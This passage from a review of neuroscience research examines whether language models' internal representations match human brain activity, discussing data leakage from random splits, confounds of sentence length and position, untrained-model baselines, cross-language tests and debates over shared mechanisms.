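Roles can also disappear when a model combines its tokens into one vector. Edge probes read the vectors of the verb and the phrase, whereas Fodor and colleagues needed one vector for the whole sentence, and a common way to get one is to average the tokens. Suppose that the vector for each noun is the sum of a part for the word ($d$ for the director, $c$ for the cameraman) and a part for its role ($a$ for agent, $p$ for patient). The average is the same whoever is the agent:

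$$\frac{(d + a) + (c + p)}{2} = \frac{(d + p) + (c + a)}{2}$$

Each token's vector contains the token's role, but averaging the vectors loses the information about which noun has which role. Real vectors are not simple sums, so the loss would rarely be complete. Still, a poor match for a sentence vector is weak evidence about the token vectors inside the model.

The main result therefore says little about layers. It used one vector per sentence from each of five models (ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI embedding model) and did not compare depths. In a separate analysis, Fodor and colleagues tested every layer of Llama 3 on the matched pairs:

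| Llama 3 layers | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | strongly negative, similar to averaged word vectors |
| 2 and 3 | slightly positive, closer to role-tagged vectors |
| 4 and above | moderately negative and nearly constant |

Sentence length and visual appearance strongly affected the similarities in the early layers, so the peak at layers 2 and 3 may not mean that roles are most brain-like there. When the researchers controlled for activity in visual areas, the best layer for all 5,778 pairs moved from layer 2 to about layer 28. In ERNIE and AMRBart, the layers differed only modestly. The results don't show that any particular layer represents roles as the brain does, or that the match improves gradually with depth.

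The sentences also limit how far the findings apply. All were short, active and in English, without pronouns or proper names, so the study can't show how names and roles interact. English relies heavily on word order to mark roles. Fedorenko (2025), in *Neuroscience of Syntax*, notes that other languages allow freer order and use prefixes and suffixes to show each word's function. In such a language, swapping the roles would change the forms of the words as well as their positions, so even averaged word vectors might reflect the difference.

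Researchers could run a more decisive test by training a role probe on the token vectors at each layer, keeping only the directions that the probe uses, and measuring whether similarities along those directions match those in the brain for the swapped sentences. If they matched, the models would contain a role code like the brain's, hidden among other information. If they didn't match even though the probes were accurate, brains and transformers would both distinguish the director from the cameraman but represent the difference differently.

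## Could the match arise without shared processing?

A model could get a high brain score without processing language as the brain does. The regression might rely on slow changes in the recordings, or the model's vectors might reflect something as simple as sentence length. The vectors might also hold so many features of the text that some would help predict almost any system that handles language.

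### Slow drift in the recordings

Brain recordings made a few seconds apart tend to resemble each other whatever the person is reading. This is a problem when researchers choose the held-out data at random.

Suppose one voxel's activity happens to stay around 0.5 while someone reads a passage of four sentences. If a random split puts three of them in the training data and the fourth in the test data, the regression can learn to predict 0.5 from vectors like those of the first three. The fourth sentence's vector is similar because the sentences share a topic and much of their preceding text, so the prediction will be good even if the voxel has no role in language. A contiguous split prevents this by holding out the whole passage.

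Schrimpf and colleagues used random splits in their 2021 comparison of 43 models. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed its three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They built a competing model that contains no information about words and only represents neighbouring sentences as similar. The first sentence of a passage might get the vector (1, 0.6, 0.1, 0) and the second (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1), with zeros in the positions for other passages. Such vectors can't predict anything with a contiguous split, but with random splits they predicted responses to the passages better than GPT2-XL did.

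The same researchers later extended the analysis to more than 40 models. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, give these results for random splits:

| Recordings | Participants | Share of the variance predicted by GPT2-XL that the wordless model also predicts |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 10 | over 80% |
| ECoG, reading 52 sentences | 5 | over 50% |
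| fMRI, listening to eight stories | 5 | nearly 100% |

Sentences in one passage are also related in meaning, so part of what the wordless model predicts may be a real response to language, which a random split can't separate from the rest.

The type of split also changes which layers score highest. For the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with random splits, and its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. The two layer profiles were negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens). The middle-layer advantage therefore holds for the passages after the correction, but not for the stories, where early layers did best.

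Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found only one that used random splits, the electrode study by Mischler and colleagues. That study provides the most detailed evidence that deeper layers match regions further from auditory cortex. Random splits distorted the ECoG results less than the fMRI results, so their effect here may be limited, but the finding needs retesting with contiguous splits.

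Kauf and colleagues reported that they also used random splits. Leakage could help explain why, in their study, another sentence from the same passage predicted brain activity almost as well as the original, although the swap also left many sentences in place.

### Sentence length, position and word meaning

With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL still predicted responses to the passages. Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of that prediction simpler features could account for. Their measure compares a regression on the simple features alone with one that also includes the language model:

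$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + model}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

If simple features explain 0.030 of the variance, the model explains 0.035 and the two together explain 0.037, then the model adds 0.007, a fifth of its own score, and $\Omega$ is 80%. The table shows the results for the two experiments in the passage dataset as the researchers added features one set at a time:

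| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static embeddings of the content words | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + embeddings for each sense of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + syntax | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only the last two rows require much processing of words in context. For the static embeddings, each pronoun was replaced with the noun it refers to, but a version without this step gave similar results. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that static fastText embeddings predicted activity better than BERT's last layer.

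The syntax row is the closest to parts of speech. The researchers represented each sentence's structure by generating 100 versions with the content words replaced by random words of the same part of speech and grammatical link, then averaging GPT2-XL's vectors for them. Adding these averages improved the result by only about 4 and 5 percentage points. But the order of the rows matters, because a feature added late can only add what the earlier ones didn't already predict. Hadidi and colleagues also found that position and word rate (here the number of words in a sentence) accounted for over 80% of what the syntax vectors alone predicted, and for about 55% of what static embeddings predicted. They conclude that this dataset can't show which linguistic features matter. Kauf and colleagues drew their conclusion about word meaning and syntax from the same recordings.

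For the ECoG sentences, a word's position in the sentence accounted for about 82% of what GPT2-XL predicted in the brain responses. For the stories, position and word rate predicted the responses better than any of the language models did.

One of the best-known results of the 2021 comparison was that models better at predicting the next word predicted brain activity better. In these datasets, that relationship was also no longer significant once the researchers used contiguous splits and left out static embeddings.

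The best reply is that the effect of position may reflect language processing. In the ECoG recordings, activity in many electrodes rises from word to word as people put together the meaning of a sentence. Attributing this rise to position in a regression may therefore explain away the process researchers want to study. Hadidi and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusions to these three datasets. The recordings contain little data, which puts a model with 1,600 numbers per vector at a disadvantage against a handful of simple features. Studies with longer stories and more data per person have often found that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better.

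### Why untrained models score above zero

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that transformers with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the transformer design itself might make a model's computation more like the brain's.

Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that the outputs of an untrained GPT2-XL reflect sentence length and position. Each layer's small network includes a function that lets positive numbers through and shrinks most negative ones towards zero, so its outputs average slightly above zero. If that average is 0.1 and the researchers add up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, the summed vector averages 0.8 for 8 tokens and 1.5 for 15. The sum therefore varies with sentence length even without training. GPT-2 also adds a vector to each token for its position in the text. These vectors are random before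 training but the same for every passage, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar sums.

Length and position accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model predicted in one passage experiment and all of it in the other. Adding the untrained model to these features didn't significantly improve prediction in any voxel after correction for the number of tests. Hadidi and colleagues found the same in all three datasets, with position and word rate accounting for more than 98%.

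This undermines the argument about the transformer design, and it also means that an untrained model can score misleadingly close to a trained one. In the two passage experiments, sentence length and position alone scored about 43% and 85% as high as the trained GPT2-XL. A modest gain from training may therefore be the difference between a model that captures language and one that captures only sentence length.

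Training changes the match. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training, up to 300 billion tokens. The match with the brain developed more closely with formal competence (knowledge of the rules of language) than with the ability to use language for other purposes. Untrained models also lacked the order in time that Raugel and colleagues found, so length and position can't easily explain it.

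### Rich features without word prediction

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed another explanation in 2023, which applies even when the controls for drift and position are perfect. To predict the next word, a model has to learn many features of language, such as word classes, topics and who did what to whom. The same features are useful for translating a sentence or answering a question about it, and the brain needs many of them to understand speech. A representation that is useful for many tasks should therefore predict brain activity whether or not the brain predicts words.

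A model that predicts brain activity doesn't necessarily perform the same task as the brain. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (Jain, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes the inference that it does as a mistake about causes. The inference holds in the other direction, since a model that closely resembles the brain should predict brain activity, and a failure to predict would count against the resemblance.

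If Antonello and Huth are right, brain scores should depend more on how rich a representation is than on how well it predicts words. The middle layers' higher brain scores fit this view, because the last layers are the ones that prepare the next word. Yang and colleagues also found that surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is to a model, didn't reproduce the rise and fall of brain scores across layers. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that, during training, word prediction was strongly linked to the match with the brain over the first 2 billion tokens and more weakly after that.

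Other evidence suggests that the match comes from word prediction. Guo and colleagues compared seven models in English, Chinese and French, and the models matched the brain better in the languages whose text they predicted better (a correlation of −0.62 between prediction error and brain score). But a model that predicts French well has probably also learned richer features of French, so either prediction or those features could explain the correlation.

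In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) ran a more direct experiment, training models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping them good at predicting text. These models did substantially worse across more than 200 language tests than similar models that matched the brain. So the information behind the match is not just drift or sentence length, since losing those would hardly make a model worse at language. But the same result would be expected under Antonello and Huth's account. If the features that predict the brain are the ones useful for many tasks, removing them should harm many tasks.

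### Are the correlations specific to human language?

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, also tested whether the correlations come from the number of voxels and whether any transformer would produce them. He used fMRI recordings of six people reading the 243 sentences from one of the passage experiments.

To test the effect of dimensionality, he compressed about 200,000 voxels per person into 50 components, which kept 75% to 80% of the variation. This did not reliably change the brain scores of intact models. The test addresses the concern about the number of voxels, but not the concern about the length of the model's vectors. His highest-scoring model, OPT-2.7B, has 2,560 numbers per vector, and each regression had only about 194 training sentences.

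As a control for language, three transformers were tested that had learned to fill in missing parts of proteins instead of missing words. They scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest text model scored 0.23, so learning from sequences is not enough to produce the match. But static word embeddings also come only from human language, and a protein model has no useful vector for "director". The result is therefore good evidence that the match depends on knowledge of words, but it is weak evidence about how the brain combines them.

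Parra also removed the models' information about word order by setting their position vectors to zero, and scores fell by up to 0.4. He takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters. But removing the position vectors could also remove information about sentence length, because the average of 8 tokens' position vectors differs from the average of 15. This might explain part of the fall, since Feghhi and colleagues found sentence length to be particularly important for these 243 sentences.

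Leakage may also have affected Parra's results, because he describes five-way cross-validation without specifying that whole passages stayed together. Scores in his models mostly rose towards the last layers, whereas GPT2-XL's middle layers did best on the same sentences with contiguous splits. He also found that decoders matched the brain better than encoders did, but he averaged all the tokens for decoders and used only the summary token for encoders. Hadidi and colleagues showed that such choices can create a difference. On the passages, decoders significantly beat encoders in 51% of comparisons when the researchers used the last token, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged or summed the tokens.

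### Stricter controls during films and stories

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) reports a larger set of controls. The study used existing electrode recordings of people watching films or listening to a podcast, and MEG recordings of people listening to stories. It tested eight decoder language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen3.

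Each model had to outperform a baseline of simple features, such as word timing and loudness, and several artificial controls. Some controls were random vectors of the same size as the model's, which tested whether vector size alone is enough to produce the match. Others were random vectors that changed as slowly over time as the model's, or the model's own vectors, either shifted in time or computed from scrambled text.

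Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic measure, 67 passed (38 for the films, 29 for the podcast and none for MEG). These came from the final layers (26), middle layers (23) and static embeddings (18), so they don't support a middle-layer advantage. Averaged over participants, the models scored 0.04 to 0.07 below the best control in every dataset.

Those negative averages make the models look worse than they are, because each model is compared with its best control. Suppose a model and five controls all have a true score of 0.01, but noise gives the controls measured scores of −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If the model's measured score is 0.01, it equals the average control but is 0.02 below the best one. This gap grows as a study includes more controls.

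The analysis may also have been too insensitive to find much. The models' average correlations with brain activity were at most 0.006, and none was clearly different from zero. Shimizu and colleagues reached 0.073 with a speech model on what appear to be the same podcast recordings. Jia summarised the electrode responses over a whole second after each word, which could blur effects that last a tenth of a second. Tests with artificial signals planted in the data showed that the method can detect a strong effect, but they did not show whether it can detect one of realistic size.

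Jia concludes that model features are useful for predicting brain activity, but that claims about shared organisation or computation need more evidence. Even the first conclusion seems too strong for these data, since about half of the individual scores (5,541 of 11,232) were above zero, as one would expect if most were noise. The study is more useful for showing which controls to include than for answering the sceptics.

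### The language a model learned from

If the transformer design were responsible for the match, the language of the training text shouldn't matter much. Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, which learned mostly from English, and Baichuan2, a Chinese model of the same size and design whose training text was about 55% Chinese. They used the recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince* in three languages. The table gives brain scores divided by the noise ceiling, with a multilingual encoder, XLM-R, for comparison:

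| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Each model matched the brain best in the language that dominated its training. A different institution scanned the speakers of each language, so differences in one model's scores between languages could reflect the scanners. Scanner differences cannot explain why the ranking of Llama 2 and Baichuan2 reversed between languages, because both models predicted the same recordings in each language.

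This is good evidence that the match depends on what a model has learned about a particular language. Drift and sentence length can't easily explain it, because they would be the same for both models. The evidence doesn't show whether the useful knowledge concerns single words or how they combine, because a model that has seen little Chinese will have poor embeddings for Chinese words and will also have learned little Chinese grammar.

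A deeper best layer can result partly from how a program splits words into tokens, rather than from a language requiring more processing. In the same study, the best layer was 1.8 layers deeper for Chinese than for English, but the difference fell to 0.7 layers when the researchers accounted for the number of tokens in each word.

### Does a match identify a mechanism?

The broadest recent case for shared processing is Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

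1. Patterns in real language cut across the levels that linguists study separately, and many are only partly regular. English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad", and whether they prefer "gave her the book" or "gave the book to her" depends on word length, meaning and what the conversation is about.
2. Programs built from explicit rules worked in narrow domains but couldn't cope with this variety. Language models are the first systems that can.
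3. They succeed because they represent all these patterns together, as activity spread over many simple units, and because they learn from the statistics of words in context instead of from rules.
4. The brain also represents information in the joint activity of many neurons, and language models' vectors predict that activity.
5. The brain has therefore probably arrived at a similar strategy, which makes language models plausible models of how people process language.

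The argument doesn't rest on brain scores alone, so leakage in a few datasets can't refute it. But its conclusion rules out little. Recurrent networks, encoders and decoders all spread information over many units and learn from context, and two systems could do both and still work out who did what to whom by different steps. Nastase and colleagues also allow that processing may advance either from one group of neurons to another or over time within the same group. This fits the timing results within single language areas, but it means the theory doesn't predict any particular match between layers and regions.

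In a 2026 reply, Murphy argues that alignment does not identify a mechanism. Other researchers have given reasons for the same view, which can be put together as follows:

1. An encoding model tests whether a layer's vectors contain information that predicts brain activity, not whether the brain uses the same algorithm.
2. Different processes can produce the same information, or information that is closely correlated with it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of predicting the brain's response to syntax from surface statistics about words, without any analysis of the sentence's structure.
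3. A high brain score is therefore compatible with several mechanisms.
4. To choose between them, researchers need evidence on which the mechanisms disagree.

The steps are sound, and the results on position and static embeddings show that the second is a problem in practice as well as in logic. The same problem appears in vision research, where *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) found that models that matched a visual region equally well could differ sharply in how that match related to their match to other regions.

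A supporter of Nastase and colleagues could argue that science often accepts the best available explanation before ruling out every alternative, and that no rule-based system both predicts brain activity and handles ordinary language. This is a fair reason to take language models seriously as hypotheses, but it gives weaker support for a specific correspondence, such as one between a model's middle layers and a stage of processing in the frontal lobe, because the correspondence differs between rival language models.

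Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, takes a position between the two. She notes that nobody built AI models to explain the brain, and proposes treating them as biologists treat laboratory animals, by changing them and studying the effects. For semantic roles, researchers could compare a model that treats the first noun as the agent with one that uses the grammar of the whole sentence. Both would choose the director as the agent in "The director brought the equipment", but only the second would do so in "The equipment was brought by the director". Brain responses to such sentences could therefore help distinguish the two mechanisms.
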